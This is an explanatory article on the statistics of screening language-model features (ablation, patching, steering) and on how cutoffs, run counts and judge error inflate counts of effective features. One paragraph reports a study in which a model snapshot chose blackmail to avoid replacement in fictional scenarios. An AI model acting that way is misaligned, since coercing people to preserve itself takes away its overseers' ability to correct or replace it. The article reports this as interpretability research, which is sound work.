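# Cutoffs and multiple comparisons when thousands of model features are screened for effects on behaviour

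## What is a feature screen, and where does the cutoff enter?

In a feature screen, researchers edit a language model's internal features one at a time, repeat the same measurement after each edit, and list the features whose edit changed some behaviour. They usually also report how many of the tested features had an effect. Feature screens are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's output by the computation inside it. Biologists run the same kind of experiment when they switch off thousands of genes one by one to find those that matter to a disease.

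Almost every edit is followed by some measured change, if only because a language model rarely gives the same answers twice. Researchers therefore choose a cutoff, the smallest change that will count as an effect. Moving the cutoff makes the list of effective features longer or shorter, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into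 a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and runs again.

An activation holds thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for a single thing. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are patterns across all the numbers. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that researchers can read and edit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features through a production model of the AI company Anthropic, but they concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

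Most features in current work come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its job is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and f₁ is a number, zero or positive, that measures how active this feature is on the current token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs whose training penalises both the distance between the activation and its reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The second penalty pushes nearly all the f's to zero. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), made for Alibaba's Qwen models, instead keep only the 50 or 100 largest f's and set the rest to zero.

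Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. All three SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, so the number of features to screen depends on a setting chosen before training. Smaller SAEs also add up to many features across layers. Qwen-Scope has between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, and the SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have about 16,000 features for each of 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 in a small model.

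### Three ways to edit a feature

**Ablation** removes a feature's contribution during a run. In the notation above, the researcher replaces x with x − f₁d₁ and runs the remaining layers on the result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this procedure. A variant sets the feature to its average value instead of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in a model.

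For example, in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found features that are active almost only on text in one language. They then deleted the part of the activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B that lay along the directions of the two features most specific to French. The model became much worse at predicting French text, while its predictions of Japanese hardly changed. Its predictions of Spanish also got worse when the deletion was made in some layers, because in several layers one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish.

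**Patching** replaces an internal activation with the one recorded on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's standard example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". If it does, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts have the same grammar and language, so the swap doesn't change those.

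The same idea works on features. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes a patch that takes the difference in feature activity between two runs, turns it back into a vector using the SAE's directions, and adds it to the second run. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with whole groups of features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

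**Steering** adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, so x becomes x + αd. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever the direction represents and a negative α pushes it away. The feature doesn't have to be active beforehand or come from an SAE. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations on those stories. The paper then steered an early snapshot of the model in fictional office scenarios where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate and adding the "calm" direction lowered it.

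### The steps of a screen

The blackmail experiment has nearly all the parts of a screen. It has a behaviour with a rate, an edit, and a second rate to set against the first. A screen runs that comparison down a long list of features:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a rule for counting. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, wanted features that make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They used 8 open-ended questions with 30 sampled responses each, and a second language model graded every response.
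2. Measure the rate without an edit. In their well-behaved models it was either zero or 0.42%, which is one response in 240.
3. Edit one feature.
4. Measure the rate again, with the same prompts and the same grader.
5. Subtract the unedited rate from the edited one. The difference is the estimated effect, in percentage points.
6. Compare the estimate with the cutoff, and call the feature effective if it is at least that large.
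7. Undo the edit, take the next feature and go back to step 3.

The cutoff enters at step 6, and steps 1 to 5 don't determine its value. Vetter and colleagues reported their results at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15% of responses. They applied these to the edited rate itself rather than to the increase over the unedited rate, which makes little difference when the unedited rate is almost zero. Each threshold is a sensible way to define a harmful feature, but a feature that reaches 7% counts as harmful only at the 5% threshold.

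Step 7 turns an experiment into a screen. It takes a lot of compute, so screens of large dictionaries rarely edit every feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from 2.1 million features and steered 1,000.

### What can go right or wrong for one feature

Each feature has a true effect, the difference that would remain after an unlimited number of runs. The screen estimates this effect from a limited number of runs, and the cutoff applies to the estimate.

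A null feature is one whose edit has no true effect on the measured behaviour. The clearest example is the ablation of a feature that is inactive on every token of every prompt and answer. Its f is zero, so subtracting fd leaves the model unchanged. The two measured rates will still differ in most comparisons, because the model draws its answers at random. Inactive features are common. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the features stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

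A feature can also be active and still be null for the behaviour being studied. Multilingual models sometimes slip into Chinese in the middle of an answer in another language. Deng, Wan and colleagues found in *SASFT* (2025) that subtracting a Chinese-language direction just before the slip made these slips rarer, while subtracting an English-language direction made little difference. The English feature may well matter to English text, but it is close to null for slips into Chinese.

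A false positive is a null feature whose estimate passes the cutoff by chance. The opposite mistake is to miss a feature that has a true effect. Power is the probability that a feature with a true effect of a given size ends up on the list, so the same screen can have high power for large effects and very little for small ones. With everything else held fixed, raising the cutoff reduces both false positives and power.

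A feature's p-value is the probability that a null feature would produce an estimate at least as extreme as the one observed. People often confuse this with the probability that the feature is null. That probability also depends on how many of the screened features are null, and one feature's p-value contains no information about the others. When every feature gets the same number of runs and the unedited rate is the same throughout, a larger estimated effect has a smaller p-value, so a cutoff in percentage points is also a cutoff in p-values.

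### An example screen with known effects

In a real model nobody knows which features are null, so when a team reports 200 effective features, neither the team nor its readers can check how many are false positives or how many effective features the team missed. In a fictional screen, the inventor sets the true effects in advance and can mark every call right or wrong. The inventor can also compare methods fairly by testing them on the same features with the same number of runs.

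The example screen tests 10,000 features for effects on a behaviour that occurs in 50% of unedited runs. Each feature gets 400 runs with the edit and 400 fresh runs without it.

| True effect of the edit | Number of features | True rate with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| +15 points | 20 | 65% |
| +4 points | 300 | 54% |
| None | 9,680 | 50% |

These numbers are invented, and real data would be messier. Real effects would spread over a range instead of taking two values, some edits would lower the rate, and some would damage the model so badly that its answers stopped making sense. A real team would probably also measure the unedited rate once and reuse it for every feature. The example uses new unedited runs for each feature to keep the comparisons separate, so a baseline that is off by chance distorts one estimate instead of all 10,000.

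If one of the 300 weak features has a true effect of 4 points but measures 6, it passes a cutoff of 5. The screen has overestimated its effect, but the feature is not a false positive, because editing it does change the behaviour. Whether a 4-point feature belongs on the list depends on what the list is for. A team looking for one feature to control the behaviour can ignore the weak ones, but a team that wants to know how many parts of the model contribute to the behaviour cannot, since 300 of the 320 features with any effect are weak.

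The effect of a given cutoff on this screen depends first on noise, the variation in a measured rate when nothing about the model has changed. Most of it comes from random sampling of answers. Setting the model to give its most likely answer every time would remove that part, but chance would still affect the choice of prompts and some of the grader's verdicts. The usual remedy is more runs per feature, because chance differences shrink as runs accumulate and true effects do not. But runs cost money, and at 800 per feature the example screen already takes eight million. Each additional run per feature adds another 10,000.

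The number of features works differently from the other two. Adding features doesn't change the noise in any single estimate, so a researcher who looks at one feature at a time won't notice a difference. But every null feature is another one that could clear the cutoff by chance, and the example screen has 9,680 of them.

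## How many features pass a fixed cutoff by chance?

A null feature passes the cutoff when chance alone moves its measured rate far enough. How often this happens depends on the size of the cutoff relative to a typical chance difference, which is usually measured by the standard error. A researcher who knows the standard error can calculate the expected number of false positives in one line of arithmetic.

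### The standard error of an effect

Score a single run 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't. If the behaviour has probability p, the average score is p. A run misses this average by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p, so the average squared miss is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of one run. Averaging n independent runs divides it by n. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages, and the variances of independent averages add up. Taking the square root turns the result back into a rate:

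SE = √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

Here p₀ is the true rate without the edit, p₁ is the true rate with it, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of runs in the two groups, or arms. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same formula to compare two language models on a benchmark, and it applies here because an edited model and its original count as two models. Miller also asks researchers to report the standard error next to every score.

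For a null feature in the example screen, both rates are 50% and both arms have 400 runs. The standard error of the change is √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. About a third of null features will show a change larger than that.

### The expected number of false positives

With a few hundred runs per arm and a rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%, chance differences follow the bell-shaped normal distribution closely. The expected number of false positives is then

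m × 2(1 − Φ(c/SE))

where m is the number of null features and c is the cutoff. The ratio c/SE is the cutoff measured in standard errors. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the probability that it lands above. The factor 2 is there because a feature can pass by lowering the rate as well as by raising it. A screen that counts only increases can drop the 2 and halve the result.

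For 10,000 null features and a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs, the formula gives:

| Runs per arm | Standard error | Pass at 5 points | Pass at 10 points | Pass at 15 points | Pass at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 4,795 | 1,573 | 339 | 47 |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 3,173 | 455 | 27 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 1,573 | 47 | 0.2 | less than 0.001 |
| 1,600 | 1.8 points | 47 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

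None of these features affects behaviour, but with 100 runs per arm, nearly half of them still show a change of at least 5 points, and 47 show a change of at least 20. A 20-point change would look like a strong result if a researcher had tested only one feature. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error, so 400 runs at a 5-point cutoff give the same count as 100 runs at a 10-point cutoff.

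The example screen has 9,680 null features and 320 with a real effect. Averaged over many hypothetical repetitions, the screen would produce about 1,520 false positives at a cutoff of 5 points, 45 at 10 points and 0.2 at 15 points. These averages would be the same if all features shared one measured baseline, but the count in any single screen could then be much further from the average.

The formula treats rates as continuous, but measured rates change in steps. With 100 runs per arm, an estimate can be 4 or 5 points but not 4.6. An exact binomial calculation gives about 5,250 false positives if a feature at exactly 5 points passes and about 4,370 if it doesn't, compared with 4,795 from the formula. The gap narrows with more runs, but a report should state whether a feature exactly at the cutoff passes.

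### How many runs a cutoff needs

The formula also works backwards. Suppose a team will accept one expected false positive among 10,000 null features. Each feature may then pass with probability 1 in 10,000, which puts the cutoff at 3.89 standard errors. With n runs in each arm and the same rate p in both,

n = 2p(1 − p) × (3.89/c)²

Halving the cutoff quadruples the number of runs needed. At a 50% base rate, a 10-point cutoff needs about 760 runs per arm, and a 5-point cutoff needs about 3,030. Using the 5-point cutoff for the whole screen would take 60 million runs, compared with the eight million that the example screen uses.

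The number of features matters much less here than most people would guess. For one expected false positive at 5 points, a screen of 1,000 null features needs about 2,170 runs per arm and a screen of a million needs about 4,790. So a dictionary a thousand times larger needs only about 2.2 times as many runs per feature, because the tails of the normal distribution thin out so fast. (The team still has to pay for a thousand times as many features.)

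These figures account only for false positives. A feature whose true effect equals the cutoff will measure below it about half the time. Miller gives a sample-size formula that also accounts for missed effects by adding a second term to the 3.89. To detect a true 5-point effect 80% of the time, and still expect only one false positive, the team needs about 4,480 runs per arm and a cutoff near 4.1 points.

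### Five points at a low base rate

A fixed cutoff passes fewer features by chance when the behaviour is rare. A behaviour that occurs in 50% of runs has a variance of 0.25 per run, while one that occurs in 2% of runs has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. With 400 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is 3.5 points at a base rate of 50% and 1.0 point at 2%. A 5-point cutoff is therefore 1.4 standard errors at 50% and 5.1 at 2%. Among 10,000 null features, the expected number of false positives is 1,573 at a base rate of 50%, 184 at 10%, and 0.004 at 2%.

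In the screen by Vetter and colleagues, a null feature is expected to produce about one harmful response out of 240. To reach even their lowest threshold of 5%, it would have to produce 12, and the probability of that is below one in a billion. At a 50% base rate with 240 runs per arm, the same 5-point cutoff would let through 27% of null features.

A low base rate can also hide real effects. A rate of 2% can't fall by more than 2 points, so a 5-point cutoff will miss every feature that the behaviour depends on, including one whose removal abolishes it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such a behaviour in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant subject, the model occasionally broke off in the middle of an answer and returned to the question. It did so successfully in 3.8% of 4,877 runs, and in 2.8%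 of 4,875 runs with 26 related features set to zero. If the runs are independent, the standard error of this one-point change is 0.36 points, which puts the change 2.8 standard errors from zero. At a 50% base rate, the same number of runs would give a standard error of 1.0 points, and the same change would be only about one standard error from zero. A difference of 2.8 standard errors is fairly good evidence in a single planned comparison, but among 10,000 null features, more than 50 would be expected to show one at least as large by chance.

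The normal approximation is also at its weakest here. With 100 runs per arm and a base rate of 2%, the formula gives 116 false positives at a cutoff of 5 points, while the exact calculation gives about 245 if a difference of exactly 5 points passes. With 400 runs per arm, the formula gives 0.004 and the exact calculation about 0.02, a difference that hardly matters in practice. In a real screen, researchers also have to compute the standard error from the measured rates. If the behaviour never appears in either arm, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that nominal 95% intervals for a single rate covered the truth only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. For small samples they recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a spread of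 possible rates and so never have zero width.

### Running the same prompts twice

So far the two arms have been unrelated. Screens usually run the same prompts with and without the edit, however, and this permits a comparison prompt by prompt. Some prompts show the behaviour both times and others show it neither time, and both kinds cancel out of the difference. Only the prompts whose outcome changes carry information:

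estimated effect = (a − b)/n

Here n is the number of prompts, a is the number that show the behaviour only with the edit, and b is the number that show it only without. If a prompt has probability u of changing in the first way and v of changing in the second, the variance of the estimate is

(u + v − (u − v)²)/n

For a null feature, u equals v, so the standard error is the square root of (u + v)/n. With 400 prompts and a 50% base rate, if half of the prompts change their outcome between arms, the standard error is 3.5 points, the same as without pairing. If only 10% change, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the expected number of false positives at a 5-point cutoff falls from 1,573 to about 16.

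The number of outcomes that change by chance depends partly on the prompts. If every prompt has a 50% chance of showing the behaviour, two fresh answers to the same prompt disagree half the time. If that chance instead ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, they disagree a third of the time, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points and the number of false positives to about 830.

A team can also start both arms from the same seed, so that they use the same random numbers to sample tokens. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, proved that this lowers the variance of the difference between two models whenever they tend to succeed and fail together under the same random numbers. In their experiments, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. They expect the largest gains for models that closely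 resemble each other, and a model with one feature edited is very similar to the original. The gain should be smaller for long answers, because the two runs continue from different texts after the first differing token.

The usual test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's. If the edit has no effect, each changed prompt is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, so a behaves like the number of heads in a + b tosses of a fair coin. The p-value comes from the binomial distribution, or for larger counts from the statistic that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses:

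(|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b)

Under the null, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. If editing a feature makes 30 of 400 prompts gain the behaviour and 10 lose it, the effect is 5 points, the statistic is 9.0, and the p-value is about 0.003. If editing a second feature makes 110 prompts gain the behaviour and 90 lose it, the effect is also 5 points, but the statistic is 1.8 and the p-value is 0.18. A fixed cutoff in points is therefore not a fixed cutoff in p-values in a paired screen, because some edits change far more outcomes than others. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies the exact version of the test to about 500 matched prompts per comparison.

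### Where the noise comes from

Two runs can differ because the model drew different tokens or because the prompts were different. Miller splits the variance of a score into the variance between prompts and the average variance within a prompt. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Asking each prompt several times reduces only the variance within prompts. Two answers per prompt remove a third of the total variance and six remove five ninths, but more answers can never remove more than two thirds.

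The split matters when a screen runs a few prompts many times each. Suppose each arm has 400 runs, with 50 answers to each of 8 prompts. If each arm draws its own 8 prompts from this evenly spread population, the standard error of the difference is 14.7 points, four times what the simple formula gives. If both arms use the same 8 prompts, the standard error is 2.9 points for a feature that has no effect on any prompt.

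Even when the same prompts are used with and without an edit, the edit may raise the rate on some prompts and lower it on others, so that its average effect over all possible prompts is zero. It can still have a sizeable effect on 8 particular prompts, and more answers to those prompts will only confirm that effect. A claim about the behaviour in general needs more prompts and a standard error that treats the prompt, not the single answer, as the independent unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats groups of paraphrases this way by resampling whole questions. It also compares two samples from the same unedited model, where every difference is noise by construction, a check that any screen could use.

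Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from sampled answers and the noise from the choice of questions across many model pairs. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from sampled answers was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question helped. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 when the analysis ignores the pairing. A paired analysis lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only evaluations with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for behaviours such as deception or refusal.

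A third source enters when another language model grades the answers. Such a judge has a sensitivity, the share of true cases that it recognises, and a specificity, the share of other answers that it correctly passes over. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the rate that a judge reports as

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

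The second term is the same in both arms, so it cancels when the screen subtracts one arm from the other. The first term shrinks every effect. With the 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in their running example, a true effect of 15 points shows up as 9 points, and a true effect of 4 points shows up as 2.4.

Judge errors do the most harm when the behaviour is rare. The same judge would report a 2% behaviour at 31%, because it wrongly flags 30% of the answers that don't show the behaviour. The standard error depends on the reported rate, so with 400 runs per arm it rises from 1.0 to 3.3 points. A 5-point cutoff would then admit about 1,270 of 10,000 null features, whereas with a perfect judge it would admit practically none. With a specificity of 95%, it would still admit about 47. Anyone relying on a low base rate to limit false positives should first measure the judge's false-alarm rate.

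All of this assumes that the judge errs equally often in both arms. If an edit makes answers longer or stranger and the change in style affects the judge's verdicts, the measured rate changes even though the behaviour hasn't, and additional runs won't reveal the mistake. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested a panel of three judges on 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Conventional standard errors in the safety and political applications were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included these sources of variance. Using one judge throughout a screen removes part of the problem, since a judge that is too strict is too strict in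 both arms, but it doesn't protect against a judge whose verdicts are affected by side effects of the edit.

### What greedy decoding removes

Many researchers try to avoid sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Repeating a prompt adds no information, so getting useful data from 400 runs takes 400 different prompts.

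Greedy decoding also changes what is being measured. In a one-token yes-or-no test, a prompt that shows the behaviour 55% of the time under sampling now always shows it, and one at 45% never does. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, where the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one sampled answer per prompt. Wang saw the same on CRUXEval, another coding test, where temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 produced similar total noise but divided it differently between prompt variation and sampling.

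Greedy decoding helps in a paired screen because the differences between prompts cancel and an outcome changes only if the edit changes the text. But almost any edit to an active feature disturbs the activations a little, which can swap two nearly tied tokens and change the rest of the answer. A feature with no particular connection to the behaviour can therefore turn it on for some prompts and off for others, so McNemar's test is still necessary. Greedy decoding can also miss an effect, since an edit that raises a prompt's rate of the behaviour from 20% to 40% when sampling may leave its greedy answer unchanged.

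Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many prompts are processed together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models greedily in 12 configurations that varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 9 points on a set of competition problems and about 1 point on a larger mathematics test. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit arithmetic. A screen that uses different batch sizes for its edited and unedited runs can therefore pick up differences that no feature caused.

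### Features that never fire

Ablating a feature that never fires leaves the model unchanged. If the edited and unedited runs use identical batches and either greedy decoding or shared seeds, their answers match word for word and the estimated effect is exactly zero. Such a feature can't pass any cutoff, so it shouldn't be counted in m.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 null features never fire during a screen with 400 runs per arm. If the arms are sampled independently, as in the example screen, those 6,000 still produce chance differences, so the table's figure of 47 false positives at a 10-point cutoff still applies. A team that excludes them can expect about 19. Under greedy decoding or shared seeds, finding them takes no extra compute, because a feature that never fires in the unedited run would not fire in the ablated run either.

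The share of silent features varies widely. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, treats a share of about 10% over 100,000 tokens (about 400 answers of 250 tokens each) as satisfactory. Larger dictionaries tend to have more features that rarely fire, and narrow sets of prompts should leave more features silent. A report on a screen should therefore give both the number of features that fired at least once and the number in the dictionary.

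Rare firing also limits how large an effect ablation can have. If a feature fires on 10 of 400 prompts and each prompt runs once in each arm with the same seed, ablating the feature can change at most 10 outcomes, so the estimated effect can't exceed 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Steering has no such limit because it also works on features that aren't firing, so all 10,000 features can produce false positives.

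## How can the same screen yield ten effective features or more than a thousand?

With a cutoff of 5 points, the example screen yields about 1,660 effective features. With 10 points it yields about 77, and with 15 points about 10. The model and the runs are the same each time. The counts differ because noise makes the measured effects of the three groups of features overlap, and each cutoff divides the overlapping range at a different point.

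### Adding up the three groups

Let δ be a feature's true effect. Its estimate follows a normal distribution centred on δ, and the feature passes if the estimate lands at or above c, or at or below −c:

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((c − δ)/SE) + Φ((−c − δ)/SE)

For a null feature δ is zero, and this becomes the chance formula from the previous section. The standard error is about 3.5 points in all three groups. At a cutoff of 5 points, a null feature passes with probability 15.7%, a feature with a 4-point effect with probability 39.4%, and a feature with a 15-point effect with probability 99.8%. Multiplying by the size of each group gives the expected counts:

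| Cutoff | Null features (of 9,680) | 4-point features (of 300) | 15-point features (of 20) | Total | Null share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 4,642 | 209 | 20 | 4,871 | 95% |
| 5 points | 1,523 | 118 | 20 | 1,661 | 92% |
| 7.5 points | 328 | 48 | 19.7 | 396 | 83% |
| 10 points | 45 | 13 | 18.5 | 77 | 59% |
| 12.5 points | 3.9 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 22 | 18% |
| 15 points | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | 2% |

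The 5-point list contains practically every strong feature, but a researcher who picks one entry at random will get a null feature eleven times out of twelve. The 10-point list still has 18 or 19 of the strong features, and most of its entries are still null. At 15 points nearly everything on the list is real, but half the strong features are missing, since their true effect equals the cutoff. (The ones that do pass are those whose estimates happened to come out high.)

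A real team sees only how many features pass the cutoff, and that total can be correct even when most of the selected features have no true effect. A cutoff of about 7.8 points would return 320 features, exactly the number with a true effect, but only about 60 of the features returned would have one.

### Why the curve is so steep

As the cutoff rises, the number of features counted as effective falls steeply and then levels off. The steep fall comes from the null features, whose estimates cluster around zero, half of them within 2.4 points. A small change to a cutoff within that cluster adds or removes hundreds of features. Raising it from 5 to 6 points, for example, removes about 690 features, about 650 of them null.

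So the steep part of the curve mostly reflects the standard error. At a cutoff of 5 points, the previous section's 10,000 null features give a count of 1,573 and the example screen gives 1,661, so the two would be hard to tell apart by count alone. The counts are 47 and 77 at 10 points, and 0.2 and 10.5 at 15 points. A team can calculate the noise-only curve from the chance formula and plot it next to its own, since the evidence about the model is in the gap between the curves rather than the height of either one.

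### More runs at the same cutoff

If the team keeps the 5-point cutoff but raises the runs from 400 to 3,200 per arm, the standard error for a null feature falls to 1.25 points, which puts the cutoff 4 standard errors from zero. The expected number of features that pass drops from 1,661 to 84, made up of 0.6 null features, 63 weak ones and all 20 strong ones.

Two teams could therefore study the same model and features with the same definition of "effective", and the team that did fewer runs would report twenty times as many effective features as the other. Readers need to know the number of runs to interpret a published count.

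The number of weak features on the list also fell, from 118 to 63. A feature with a true effect of 4 points doesn't meet a 5-point standard and can pass only by chance, so this drop isn't a loss of power. With unlimited runs, none of the 300 weak features would pass and the list would settle at 20 features.

At 3,200 runs the curve also develops a plateau. The count is 21 at a cutoff of 7.5 points, 20 at 10 points and 19.6 at 12.5 points, so the exact cutoff hardly matters in this range. The plateau exists because no feature in the example has a true effect between 4 and 15 points. At 400 runs, noisy estimates fill this gap and hide it. Real effects probably have no such gap. If they range continuously from large to tiny, the curve will slope everywhere even with unlimited runs, and the number of effective features will depend on the minimum effect size chosen.

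### Absolute, percentile and cumulative-share cutoffs

So far every cutoff has been absolute, meaning that a feature passes if its effect reaches a stated size. Many studies instead use a percentile cutoff and keep, say, the 2% of features with the largest estimated effects. Others use a cumulative-share cutoff. They rank features by absolute effect and keep them from the top until the sum of their absolute effects reaches a chosen share of the total.

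The three rules react very differently to noise. For the example screen they give:

| Rule | 400 runs per arm | 3,200 runs per arm | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of at least 5 points | 1,661 features (92% null) | 84 (1% null) | 20 |
| Largest 2% of estimates | 200 (75% null) | 200 (9% null) | 200 |
| Half of the summed absolute effects | about 2,360 (93% null) | about 2,150 (86% null) | 133 |

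Of these cutoffs, only an absolute one can be used to count the features that change the behaviour by at least a given amount, and only when the standard error is small compared with the cutoff. It also needs a unit that means the same thing in any layer of any model, such as percentage points of a behaviour. A score computed from a model's internals may not meet this requirement.

A percentile cutoff would return 200 features even from a screen of pure noise. It can identify the highest-scoring features, and it works well for comparing lists because it makes them equally long. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores on each of 46 tasks. Pairs of tasks from the same domain, such as two forms of physical reasoning, shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and pairs from different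 domains shared 3.0%. This design can't determine how many neurons matter to a task, and Han and colleagues don't try to.

The rule also selects a fixed number of features, even when fewer have any effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which tested ways of ranking features in two small models, found that ablating features one at a time had exactly zero effect for most of them. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The method put the remaining features in random order, so more than half of a 400-feature list for Gemma would be picked at random.

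Changing the cutoff can also reverse comparisons between groups. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counts the neurons in Llama-3.1 that are specific to each of several languages. At a top-1% cutoff, Chinese has 681 and Maltese has 617. At 2%, Maltese is ahead, with 1,578 against 1,150, and at 5% it has more than twice as many as Chinese. A reader who saw the counts at only one cutoff could be confident but wrong about which language takes up more neurons.

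Some teams choose an absolute threshold by looking at the size of the result, so it works partly like a percentile rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swept the threshold of a method that prunes connections from a model to leave a circuit (a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a task). It discarded settings that hurt performance too much or gave circuits outside an expected size range, and a human reviewer then picked one threshold per model. This is a sensible way to get a usable circuit, but the circuit's size isn't much of a finding because the selection partly determined it.

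Cumulative share performs worst in the table. Each null feature adds the absolute value of its noise to the total, about 2.8 points on average at 400 runs, and absolute values don't cancel. As a result, the estimates in the example add up to nearly 29,000 points, although the true effects add up to 1,500. Even with 3,200 runs per arm, the rule returns sixteen times too many features. It is a reasonable measure of how concentrated the effects are only when noise is a small part of the total.

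### A growth ratio that moved from 21 to 3

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) examines whether larger SAEs find more features that matter to a model's output, or just more features. It compares seven SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. Ablating every feature would have taken too long, so Sarkar and Deka used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from the slope (gradient) of the output with respect to each feature. A feature's score was the absolute value of its slope times its activity, averaged over 200 prompts.

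Sarkar and Deka set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the scores in the smallest sparse autoencoder (SAE) and kept that value for the larger ones. Between the smallest and the largest SAE, the number of features that fire grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. They conclude that most of the features a larger SAE adds have little influence on the output.

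They then moved the threshold and recalculated the growth:

| Threshold, as a multiple of the set value | Growth in features above it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 12.3-fold |
| 1 | 4.35-fold |
| 3 | 3.1-fold |
| 10 | 4.4-fold |

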